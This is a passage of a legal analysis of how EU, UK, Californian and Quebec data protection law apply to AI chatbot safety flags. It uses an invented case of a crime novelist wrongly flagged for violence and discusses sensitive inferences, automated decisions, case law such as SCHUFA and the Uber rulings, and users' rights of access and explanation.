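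Whether a user can object to processing depends on the company's legal ground for it. Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims. This right does not cover processing based on contract, legal obligation or vital interests. When a company lists three or four grounds for one broad purpose, the novelist cannot tell from the policy whether the right to object applies to the note.

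### When an inference becomes special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special category data unless an exception applies. These are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A safety inference about a sensitive trait needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

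The leading case on inferred traits is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known as OT. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The court held that publishing data that allows this deduction counts as processing special category data.

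Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a deduction about someone's health gets the same protection as a deduction about their politics. The wording left room to argue otherwise, because the article uses "revealing" for political opinions and religion but "concerning" for health and sex life, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The CJEU rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data refers to data that "reveal" information about someone's health.

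A deduction does not have to be certain to count as sensitive data. In Lindenapotheke (2024), a German pharmacy sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines online. An order did not prove that the customer was ill, because they might have been buying for a relative. The court nevertheless treated the order details as health data, even if the medicines were meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability" (quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*). Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* reads the judgment as requiring a link between the product, its medical use and an identifiable person. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the court went against the opinion of its advocate general, the independent adviser who proposes how to decide a case.

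Older case law was more favorable to companies. In *Data protection in the age of Big Data*, Wachter described a 2012 judgment under which data counted as indirectly sensitive only if someone intended to infer the trait and the source was reliable enough to support the inference. Wachter rejected both conditions. Someone who suffers discrimination because a company wrongly classified them as a woman is harmed as much as if the classification were correct. The CJEU took the same view in Meta v Bundeskartellamt, holding that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

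Under California's privacy act, by contrast, a business's purpose matters. Consumers have a right to limit the use of their sensitive personal information, but the right does not cover information that a business collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer.

### Self-harm scores and extremism labels

A finding that a user intends self-harm is almost certainly health data, because the GDPR's definition includes mental health and the finding reveals something about it. It remains health data even if the finding is wrong, for example because the user was quoting a song. The company cannot claim that it inferred the trait by accident, since the classifier exists to detect it, so the inference would have had a good chance of counting as sensitive even under the older test of intention.

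It is less clear whether a score for self-harm as a topic counts as health data. A student who asks for help with an essay on suicide prevention may get a high score for topic and a low score for intent, which together suggest an essay more than an illness. If a classifier gives every message a self-harm score and any probability is enough to make that score health data, the company holds health data about every user, including those who only ask for recipes. The court's phrase "a certain degree of probability" implies some minimum, but Lindenapotheke sets no figure. A sensible reading would exclude a score of 0.01 and include one high enough to make the company act.

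An extremism label reveals political opinions or religious beliefs if it identifies a cause, for example by recording that a user supports a particular far-right or jihadist movement. A bare label such as "violent extremism" is a less clear case because it does not name a cause. But it usually implies that the user has one, and anyone who can open the chat will see which. In Catt v United Kingdom (2019), the police had kept a peaceful protester's details in a database on "domestic extremism", and the European Court of Human Rights treated the records as revealing political opinions. A label that covers practical help with weapons and does not mention motive probably falls outside Article 9.

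The rule that a company's aim is irrelevant matters most for incidental details. A written note might include that the novelist has depression, goes to a certain mosque or is in a same-sex relationship. These details are special category data even though the reviewer did not need them to judge the risk of violence. The problem arises when a model writes free text rather than giving a category score, and a company can reduce it by instructing the model to leave such details out.

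In Meta's case, the CJEU added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Taken literally, and combined with the broad reading, this would require an Article 9 exception for a vast number of ordinary chats before safety review begins. Wachter had warned that "Everything is potentially sensitive data, we just do not know it yet". A court might eventually look for a limit, but one that left self-harm labels outside Article 9 would be odd, because the sensitive fact is explicit in the label.

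### Looking for an exception in Article 9

Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. In *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, Barczentewicz considered only two of Article 9's exceptions likely to be relevant in business, and one of them is consent. The table compares the exceptions a company might try to rely on when making inferences about self-harm.

| Exception | Main condition | Fit with safety review |
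|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The user agrees specifically to this use and can refuse or withdraw | Good for an optional feature, poor for scanning everyone |
| Vital interests | The person is physically or legally unable to consent | Possible in an emergency, not for routine screening |
| Data made public | The user clearly chose to make the data available to the general public | Private chats do not qualify |
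| Health care | A professional bound by secrecy is responsible for the processing | A chatbot company is not normally a care provider |
| Substantial public interest | EU or national law permits the processing, with safeguards | Depends on the country |

Explicit consent could work for Trusted Contact, because an adult chooses to switch it on and can agree to the use of health data then. It could also work for linked parent and teenager accounts, subject to national rules on the age at which a child can consent. But the company cannot rely on consent given through optional features if it wants to screen everybody.

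The vital interests provision is narrower in Article 9 than in Article 6 because it applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. Someone typing to a chatbot can usually answer a request for consent, even if they would say no. After an overdose they may be unable to answer, and the exception may then cover a call for help, but it does not obviously cover the months of screening beforehand.

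Substantial public interest is the most promising exception for general screening, but it needs a suitable law to support it. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 permits some processing without consent to protect children and adults at risk from harm, for instance when asking for consent would undermine that protection. The GDPR has no equivalent provision and leaves this to EU or national legislation. OpenAI's European policy gives vital interests as the ground for teen safety alerts but does not state which Article 9 exception applies to them or to other self-harm inferences.

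Facebook met the same difficulty years earlier. In November 2017, it announced that it was expanding its use of AI to find posts and live videos in which people expressed thoughts of suicide. The software sent likely cases to trained reviewers, who could offer the user help or contact emergency services. Facebook planned to offer the system in most of the world but not in the EU, where the GDPR would apply from May 2018. In 2020, its sister service Instagram introduced automated detection of self-harm content in the EU and the UK but, citing data protection, did not refer cases to human reviewers.

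Neither decision proves that the full system would have been unlawful, since no court ruled on it and a company may hold back a feature out of caution. The partial launch does show where Facebook thought the risk lay. Hiding a harmful post is mainly a decision about content, whereas sending a case to a reviewer who may call an ambulance depends on a judgment about a person's mental health. OpenAI now makes such mental health judgments about European users, at least for teenagers with linked accounts, and the law on sensitive inferences has become stricter since Facebook made its choice.

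### Suspected crimes

Article 10 restricts personal data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". A company can process such data only under the control of an official authority or if EU or national law authorises it with proper safeguards. If a note that a user "appears to be planning violence" falls under Article 10, a legitimate interest is not enough to justify it.

The article covers more than convictions. In GC and Others (2019), a case about search results, the CJEU held that information about a prosecution counts even if the proceedings never established that the person committed the offence. That case involved a formal accusation by the state, and it is unsettled whether a private company's suspicion also counts. The harm to the person can be similar, which favours a broad reading, but under that reading a shop would need statutory permission to record that it suspected a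 customer of theft.

The novelist's note is also weak as offence data because it predicts an act rather than recording one. In many legal systems, a person who plans an assault on their own commits no offence until they take a further step. But preparing a terrorist attack is often a crime in itself, so the same words may describe an offence in one case and not in another. A label that a user has already committed fraud fits Article 10 better.

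UK law defines criminal offence data more widely than EU law. Section 11 of the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly includes the "alleged commission of offences", so a note accusing a user of fraud counts even without a charge or trial. A note about a vague plan to hit a neighbour may still fall outside the definition. The act also gives wider permission to process this data, allowing processing that is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts if asking for consent would undermine that aim. In the EU, a company has to look for an equivalent permission in each member state's law.

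### Training classifiers on flagged chats

A flagged chat is still useful to the company after the review because it can help train the next classifier. Wisniak writes that an automated moderation system needs examples from the platform where it will work, but that some platforms' own privacy rules prevent them from collecting enough. Wisniak also found that companies often overlook consent and purpose limitation, the rule that they may use personal data only for specified or compatible purposes.

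Anthropic addresses purpose limitation by telling users in advance how it will use their chats. According to the July text that ConductAtlas reproduces, users can opt out of model training on their chats, but the company will still use chats flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". The last aim is broader than the others, and an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed only improving the detection and enforcement of its usage policy. OpenAI ties training on chats to the user's setting or feedback, and names legitimate interests as the legal ground.

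A company that announces a purpose has specified it, but still needs a legal ground for it. Training a classifier to tell fiction from planning is close to the purpose of the original review, and users benefit from fewer mistakes. General safety research is less closely related to that purpose. If the company did not announce the use beforehand, it would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering how closely the two are linked, what users expected, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect users, and how well the company protects the data.

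Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID before training on it. This is a safeguard, but the company reserves the power to reconnect the two to enforce its terms. For Anthropic, the chats are therefore pseudonymised and still count as personal data.

Even if the novelist opted out of training, a classifier's mistaken flag can override that choice. If a reviewer marks the chat as a false alarm, it can be used to train the next classifier not to flag novelists. In the invented case, the reviewer confirmed the mistake, so the chat becomes a training example of planned violence, and other writers may be wrongly flagged too.

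Datasets of self-harm chats also need an Article 9 exception. The Digital Omnibus, as the European Commission proposed it, would add one for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. That exception would be little help with a self-harm classifier, because its developer collects the sensitive examples on purpose.

### Impact assessments

Article 35 requires a company to assess the impact of processing before starting it if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Safety review meets at least one of the article's examples of such processing, and probably two, because it can involve systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with significant effects, and large-scale processing of special category data. The profiling example does not require the decision to be fully automated, so a company cannot avoid the duty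 by adding a human reviewer.

The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users and set out measures to reduce them. In the novelist's case, a useful assessment would estimate how often the classifier flags fiction, specify what a reviewer must read before confirming a note and address whether the company could discard low scores. The company should also ask users or their representatives for their views where appropriate. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead.

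Both OpenAI and Anthropic use Irish companies as controllers for users in the European Economic Area, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the likely lead regulator. The Commission can demand to see a company's data protection impact assessment, but the GDPR does not require the company to publish it. Article 35 also calls for a review when the risk changes. OpenAI changed the risk when it introduced safety summaries, because a mistaken inference that previously affected only one chat could now influence later ones.

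## When a flag counts as an automated decision

The company that flagged the crime novelist has to assess the risks of its profiling whether a person or a program closes the account. The difference matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to face decisions that software makes alone, for instance by profiling them, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects.

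A flag falls under Article 22 only if it amounts to a decision, no human played a meaningful part in it, and it has a serious effect on the user. Most flags fail at least one of these conditions, because a reviewer dismisses the case or the only result is a more cautious answer. A flag that locks someone out of their account without anyone looking at the case probably meets all three.

The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, although the text calls it a right. Users therefore don't have to invoke it, which matters because many never learn about the flag. A company that makes such a decision breaks the law unless one of three exceptions applies. The rule fits the rest of the regulation, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes as having a clear preference for keeping humans in the loop.

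### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

In SCHUFA Holding (2023), the CJEU explained what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a loan applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked about the underlying data, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

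The CJEU disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so that the word can include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The CJEU held that producing the score in that situation is itself an automated decision, provided the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person.

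The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

### Whether a safety score is in the same position

Like the lender in the SCHUFA case, a reviewer who receives a safety score has the formal power to decide but may simply follow the score. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a chatbot company usually produces the score and closes the account itself. The user can hold that one company responsible for both, so the gap in legal protection that worried the court does not arise. The ruling also refers only to a third party that receives the score, so a company could argue that the ruling does not cover its own reviewers.

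This argument would not help the company much. If the SCHUFA ruling did not apply, a court would ask whether software alone was responsible for the ban instead of the score. The answer would again depend on what the reviewer contributed. SCHUFA could not escape Article 22 by selling its scores to others, so it would also be odd if a company could escape it by employing the people who follow its scores.

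How strongly reviewers draw on a score is a question of fact, and the share of flags they confirm is not enough to answer it. If reviewers confirm 98% of flags, they may be approving everything, or the classifier may be accurate and send them only clear cases. A company could find out which by adding some harmless chats to the queue, each with a false note attached, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch hardly any, the decision is in effect automated.

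SCHUFA applies more directly when one company acts on an inference that another company made. If an app developer closes a customer's account because OpenAI's moderation classifier gave a message a high score, the developer has drawn strongly on another company's score to end a contract. OpenAI advises developers against making such decisions automatically, but this advice does not protect customers when a developer ignores it.

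It is less certain that OpenAI would also have made a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA produced its scores as a controller, for its own business. A company that scores text only on a developer's instructions may instead be a processor, the GDPR's term for an organisation that handles data on someone else's behalf. The developer would then carry most of the responsibility.

### What human involvement must amount to

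A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's national regulators wrote in their 2018 guidelines that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in April 2023 to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its risk team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court described the employees' role as not much more than a purely symbolic act. The court found that Uber had not shown what qualified the employees to judge or that they had a real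 influence on the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers first.

In the Ola case, the court also held that Article 22 covered drivers' "fraud probability scores". These scores are the closest equivalent in the case law to a safety score, since both estimate from someone's behaviour whether they are misusing a service. The drivers had more to lose than most chatbot users because they depended on the apps for their income. That difference matters when judging how serious the effect was, but the court's view of human review does not depend on it.

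The Uber ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which alone knows how long its reviewers spent on a case, what they saw on the screen and how often they disagreed with the software. A company that keeps no record of this will struggle to show that its review was meaningful, even if it was.

The novelist's case would probably fail the test, because the reviewer took less than a minute and nobody asked the novelist about the chat. A court would have even more reason to call the ban solely automated if the reviewer could see only the note and the passages the model had picked out.

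A quick review can still be meaningful, since a trained person can read a short, explicit threat in thirty seconds and judge it correctly. Anthropic's review for its computer-use feature is harder to assess because staff read the model's report before any of the exchanges behind it. When a user stood to lose something, a person did look at the evidence, including a random sample. That is considerably more than approving the report unchecked, but we don't know how often reviewers who already agreed with the report changed their minds.

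### Legal and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. Under the regulators' guidelines, a decision has a "similarly significant" effect if it can seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a long-lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Two Dutch cases show how far the category may extend.

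One case concerned SyRI, a system that the Dutch state used to look for welfare fraud. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021), van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how it worked. Public bodies supplied data to the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes and compared the records with a secret model of risk indicators. One indicator was a sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year. The Bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those cases to the ministry responsible for welfare, which examined them further. The result was a risk report, which meant that the person was "considered worth investigating", and a safety flag means roughly the same about a user.

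In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that a risk report had no legal effect in itself but had a similarly significant effect on the person's private life. The court took into account that the authorities could store reports for up to two years and pass them to the police and prosecutors on request. On this reasoning, a flag can seriously affect a person before anyone acts on it.

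The judgment is only indirect authority on safety flags. The court left open whether a risk report met the exact definition in Article 22, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the ruling gives little guidance on automated fraud detection in general because it is tied to the circumstances of the case. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of government data about people who could not opt out of the welfare system. A flag that a chatbot company's reviewer dismisses the next day is much less serious than a SyRI report, but a flag that stays on an account for years, and that the company may later pass to the police, comes closer.

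The other case is Mekić v X, decided by the Amsterdam District Court in July 2024. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher and paying subscriber to the social network X, had posted criticism of an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material. X's automated system wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted the account, which made Mekić harder to find in searches. X did not tell Mekić, who learned of the problem from other people. As in the novelist's case, the system treated a text about a crime as evidence against its author.

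The court held in one ruling that X had broken its contract by restricting a service Mekić had paid for, and in another that the restriction was an automated decision under Article 22. Mekić could still log in and post, but used the account professionally, and the court considered the effect significant. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow this district court's ruling, but it shows that restricting an account can fall under Article 22 even if the company doesn't close it.

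### Five outcomes

The table applies these tests to the things a chatbot company may do after a flag.

| Outcome | Human involvement | Effect on the user | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused answer | None | Usually small | Rarely |
| Silent switch to a restricted model or mode | Usually none | Depends on its length and on the user's work | For some users |
| Age prediction | None at first | Moderate for an adult, greater if it closes the account | Uncertain |
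| Account ban | Varies | Ends a contract | Yes, unless a person really reviews the case |
| Alert to parents or police | Usually a reviewer | Potentially severe | Only if the review is a formality |

**A refused answer** is an automated decision, but its effect is rarely as serious as being denied a loan. A novelist whose question is refused can rephrase it or look in a library. But if a classifier keeps blocking a nurse who asks about overdoses for work, the combined effect may be significant even though no single refusal is.

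**A silent switch** is closer to Mekić's case. OpenAI's models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company has rated as higher risk for hacking. Most users would hardly notice, but a security tester, who is paid to find weaknesses in clients' systems, might lose a tool they need for work. The Amsterdam court's emphasis on professional use suggests that this effect is significant enough to count. Safety summaries are a weaker example, because ChatGPT uses them only when a later conversation raises a serious concern, and the GDPR is unlikely to treat withholding a few details as comparable to refusing a loan. Users who don't know about a silent measure can't ask for a person to review it.

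**An age prediction** restricts what an adult can see, but at OpenAI the adult can lift the restriction with a selfie or an identity document. A regulator could regard this as a brief inconvenience, or it could decide that having to hand over a face scan to regain ordinary access seriously affects a person, especially one without valid papers. If a service does not admit minors at all, it may close the account based on the same prediction, which makes the case for applying Article 22 much stronger.

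Age prediction is meant to find children, but the GDPR's preamble states that solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child. The preamble is not binding on its own, and the regulators' guidelines accept that such decisions may sometimes be necessary to protect a child's welfare. Giving a suspected teenager a safer version of the product fits that purpose well. Excluding them from the service without human review is harder to justify on that ground, because it may cut them off from help as well as from risk.

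**An account ban** is the clearest case because it ends a contract, which is a legal effect even if the user never paid. Whether Article 22 applies then depends almost entirely on human involvement in the decision. The article may also apply when OpenAI blocks the safety identifier of someone who uses another company's app, if software alone makes the decision, the person is identifiable and they depend on the app. Such a block would be hard to defend because OpenAI cannot currently reverse it, and Article 22 requires a real opportunity to have a human change the outcome.

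**An alert to parents or police** can have the most serious effects. Officers may arrive at a user's door, or a parent may learn something that a teenager had good reason to hide. At OpenAI, people review a case before the company alerts a trusted contact or the police. Article 22 does not apply if those reviewers read enough of the conversation and are free to decide against an alert. A review can meet both conditions within the hour that OpenAI aims for in Trusted Contact cases.

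A company may also have difficulty arguing that it only passes on information and that the parents or the police decide what to do. SCHUFA made that argument about its scores and lost. The SyRI judgment weakens it further because the court considered the effect of the report itself, not only the investigation that might follow.

### The exceptions and their safeguards

If Article 22 applies, the company may make the decision automatically only if it is necessary for a contract with the user, EU or national law authorises it, or the user has given explicit consent. Legitimate interests, the usual ground for safety review, is not one of these exceptions. A company can therefore have a valid ground for scoring every conversation but no right to close accounts based on the scores alone.

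Under the contract exception, the company has to show that it could not reasonably reach the same result in a less intrusive way. According to the regulators' guidelines, the volume of cases can make human involvement impractical, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. A chatbot company could use this argument for banning thousands of fake accounts that a spammer opens overnight. The argument is less convincing for individual bans over suspected violence, which are rare enough for people to review. In the novelist's case, the company had already assigned a reviewer, so it would have difficulty claiming that human review was impossible.

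The exception for decisions authorised by law applies only if an EU or national law permits the automated decision and protects the user. A company's own terms of use don't count. Recital 71, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion, and ensuring "the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller". These purposes sound like safety review, but they are examples of what a law may authorise, so the company still needs such a law. "Security" also fits hacking and mass spam better than it fits a user's suicidal thoughts, which don't endanger the service.

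Explicit consent is available for optional features, but a company could hardly ask a suspected attacker to agree to an automatic ban.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the user obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The preamble also mentions an explanation of the decision as a safeguard. These safeguards apply after the decision and don't replace an exception, so an automatic ban that no exception covers is unlawful even with an excellent appeals process.

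Under Article 22(4), a company cannot base one of these decisions on special category data unless the user has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the company must also protect the user's rights. The exceptions do not include vital interests, the ground OpenAI's European policy gives for safety alerts about teenagers. If OpenAI sent such an alert based on a self-harm score alone, it could not satisfy Article 22(4) by arguing that the alert might save a life. Human review therefore helps make these alerts lawful, in addition to catching mistakes.

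### The United Kingdom, California and Canada

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, so a chatbot ban would normally qualify, as in the EU.

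British law now generally permits significant automated decisions that don't use special category data. A company can rely on ordinary legitimate interests to close the novelist's account automatically, but it must tell the novelist about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act still tightly limits two kinds of significant automated decision that matter for safety review. If a decision uses special category data, such as a finding about self-harm, the company needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, a contract must also make the decision necessary, or a law must require or permit it. The Act also bars companies from basing significant automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal ground that needs no balancing test. A company can scan for threats on that ground, but before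 it bans anyone it must either involve a person or do a balancing test.

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making under the state's privacy act. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer who spent less than a minute on the novelist's chat would probably not meet the requirement to analyse the output.

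This would not help the novelist, because closing a chatbot account is not normally a "significant decision" in California. The term covers decisions to provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. It does not cover general access to an AI model, even for someone who relies on it heavily. There could be an exception if someone receives a listed service through the account, for example if a clinic treats patients through a chatbot. For ordinary users, the rules on notice, opting out and access to information about the decision would not apply to the ban.

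Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has no equivalent to Article 22. Under Quebec's law, a business that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing must tell them so by the time it informs them of the decision, and must give them a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. This rule applies even if the decision has no significant effect, so it could cover smaller measures than bans. Unlike Article 22, it does not prohibit such decisions.

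### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions unless an exception applies. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would rewrite it to say that companies may make such decisions when certain conditions are met. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

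EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* criticises both changes. EDRi thinks that turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions would make automation look generally acceptable. It expects the new necessity test to become circular, because a company could design its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that it needs them. It lists content moderation among the areas where companies could plausibly say that the scale of their work requires automation. It also warns that human intervention could become a formality, carried out late by people with little information, time or authority.

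The change to necessity would affect safety review more directly than the change of wording. In principle, a rule that permits a decision only under three conditions allows the same decisions as one that forbids it with three exceptions, but the new wording might encourage companies to challenge the CJEU's view that Article 22 is a prohibition. On necessity, the novelist can currently argue that the automatic ban was unnecessary because a competent person could have read the chat. Under the Commission's text, that argument would no longer be enough.

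Even then, the company would have to show that closing the account was necessary for the contract in some other sense, and the novelist would keep the right to human intervention. The stricter rule for special category data would also still apply, so the change would make little difference to automated decisions about self-harm.

Member states reversed the first change but, judging by their drafts, kept the second. EDRi welcomed the first Council draft because it appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its preamble kept the Commission's point that a company may decide automatically even if a human could also decide. The preamble added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive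 one. This would limit which automated method a company uses but would not require it to consider a human reviewer instead.

A 22 June draft mandate for negotiations on the European Commission's proposal contained the same passage in its preamble. If the mandate the Council adopted on 21 October follows that draft, member states are defending the prohibition but accepting a looser test of necessity. The looser test would help a company that bans users automatically more than the restored wording would hurt it.

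The Council's October mandate would also apply safeguards and the right to object whenever a company processes personal data to develop or run an AI system, whatever its legal ground, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. Safety classifiers are AI systems, so a user could probably object to profiling even where the company relies on contract or vital interests, which the current right to object does not cover. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen notes that any of it can still change before the Council and Parliament agree.

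## What a user can find out about a flag

When the company closes the crime novelist's account, it may say only that the novelist broke the rules. The score, the note and the reviewer's decision stay in the company's files. Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets the novelist ask for them.

The novelist doesn't have to give a reason for the request. The company must confirm whether it holds personal data about the novelist. If it does, it must provide a free copy and state why it uses the data, which categories it holds, who has received them and how long it will keep them. If it made an automated decision under Article 22, it must also explain the logic and the expected consequences. It has a month to answer and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

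### What the company would have to hand over

The stored score and the note are both personal data, so the novelist is entitled to a copy of them. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access expressly include data that a company infers, such as the results of algorithms. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion supporting Danny Mekić's access request to X, relies on these guidelines and adds that the copy must include enough context to be understood. A copy showing only "0.87" would not be enough, because the novelist also needs to know that the score is for violence and runs from 0 to 1.

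The right of access also covers the reviewer's rating. The CJEU has held that patients can obtain the diagnoses and assessments in their medical records, and a reviewer's finding about a user is a similar record. An Amsterdam court took a narrower view in 2021, when Uber drivers asked for internal notes about themselves. According to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*, the court held that the notes were employees' opinions and that the drivers could see only the facts behind them. This ruling is hard to reconcile with Nowak, which held that an examiner's opinions were the candidate's personal data.

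The novelist probably can't find out who the reviewer was. In Pankki (2023), a case about a Finnish bank's customer records, the CJEU held that customers can learn when and why staff looked at their data. Customers can learn the employees' names only if they need the names to exercise their rights, and even then the employees' rights must be considered.

The threshold that triggers a flag applies to all users and contains no information about the novelist, so Article 15 would cover it only as part of the logic of an automated decision.

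If the company had reported the novelist to the police, its record of the report would be personal data too. The company might claim it doesn't have to list the police as a recipient, because the GDPR's definition of "recipient" excludes authorities that receive data for a particular inquiry. That exception fits a police request better than a referral, which the company makes on its own initiative and often before any inquiry exists.

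### How far each right reaches inferred data

Companies have reason to prefer a right of access that covers only what users typed. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, point out that such a right would mostly tell people what they already know. They examined how far each right in the GDPR extends to inferred data and to the categories and profiles companies assign to people. The table gives their results, which they based mainly on the wording of the law.

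| Right | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the company | Ambiguous | Partially |
| Access | Partially | Partially |
| Correction | No | No |
| Deletion | Yes | No |
| Restriction of use | Only after an objection | Only after an objection |
| Transfer to another service | Probably not | No |
| Objection and protection from automated decisions | Yes | Yes |

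On this reading, the novelist could object to the note and have it deleted, but could see only part of it and could not correct it. The first two rows now seem too cautious, because in February 2025 the CJEU treated a credit profile as something its subject can obtain through the right of access. The court also repeated an earlier ruling that the duty to inform people covers data a company generates itself.

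### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading judgment on explanations of automated decisions, concerned a credit profile. A mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave CK a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

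A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor, and the scores the same method had produced over the six months before and after.

The CJEU held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because the explanation is meant to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it. The company must show which of their data it used, however complex the system is. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

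This last method suits language models, which don't use a short list of factors with fixed weights. The company could add a sentence to the novelist's chat stating that the attack is a scene in a book, then rerun the model that wrote the note. If the new note no longer mentions planning violence, the novelist knows to prove that the attack is fictional. If the note stays the same, the novelist has evidence that the model cannot distinguish fiction from planning, at least in this chat.

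The novelist should get the written reasoning that the model produced at the time, because it contains personal data. But that text may not be an adequate explanation, because the court requires the company to explain what it "actually applied", and a model's stated reasons do not always match what determined its answer. For the same reason, if Dun & Bradstreet's real profile of CK differed from the favourable score it had sent CK, it had to disclose that profile and explain how it had arrived at it.

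Courts have applied the right to an explanation only to decisions covered by Article 22, which leaves a large gap. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticised the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for this limit. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which could also cover other decisions. In 2020, Austria's regulator granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. The CJEU's ruling concerned only Article 22 decisions, so it did not settle whether the right extends further.

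If a company proves that its human review was meaningful, it may therefore have to give the novelist the note but not explain how its model produced it. In the invented case, the review was probably too cursory to take the ban outside Article 22, so the company would owe that explanation too.

### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's three rulings on Uber and Ola also decided what the companies had to disclose. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, in the case about closed accounts, the court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data it had based the closures on, so that they could check whether the data was accurate and lawfully used.

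The other two cases were about systems that set fares, matched drivers with passengers and calculated fraud probability scores. Metikoš reports that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind the automated decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The companies had to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. In the novelist's case, this standard would require the company to describe the factors its model uses and which of them mattered most, but not to publish the model.

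Uber did not hand over the data promptly after losing the case. In October 2023, a court found that it had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

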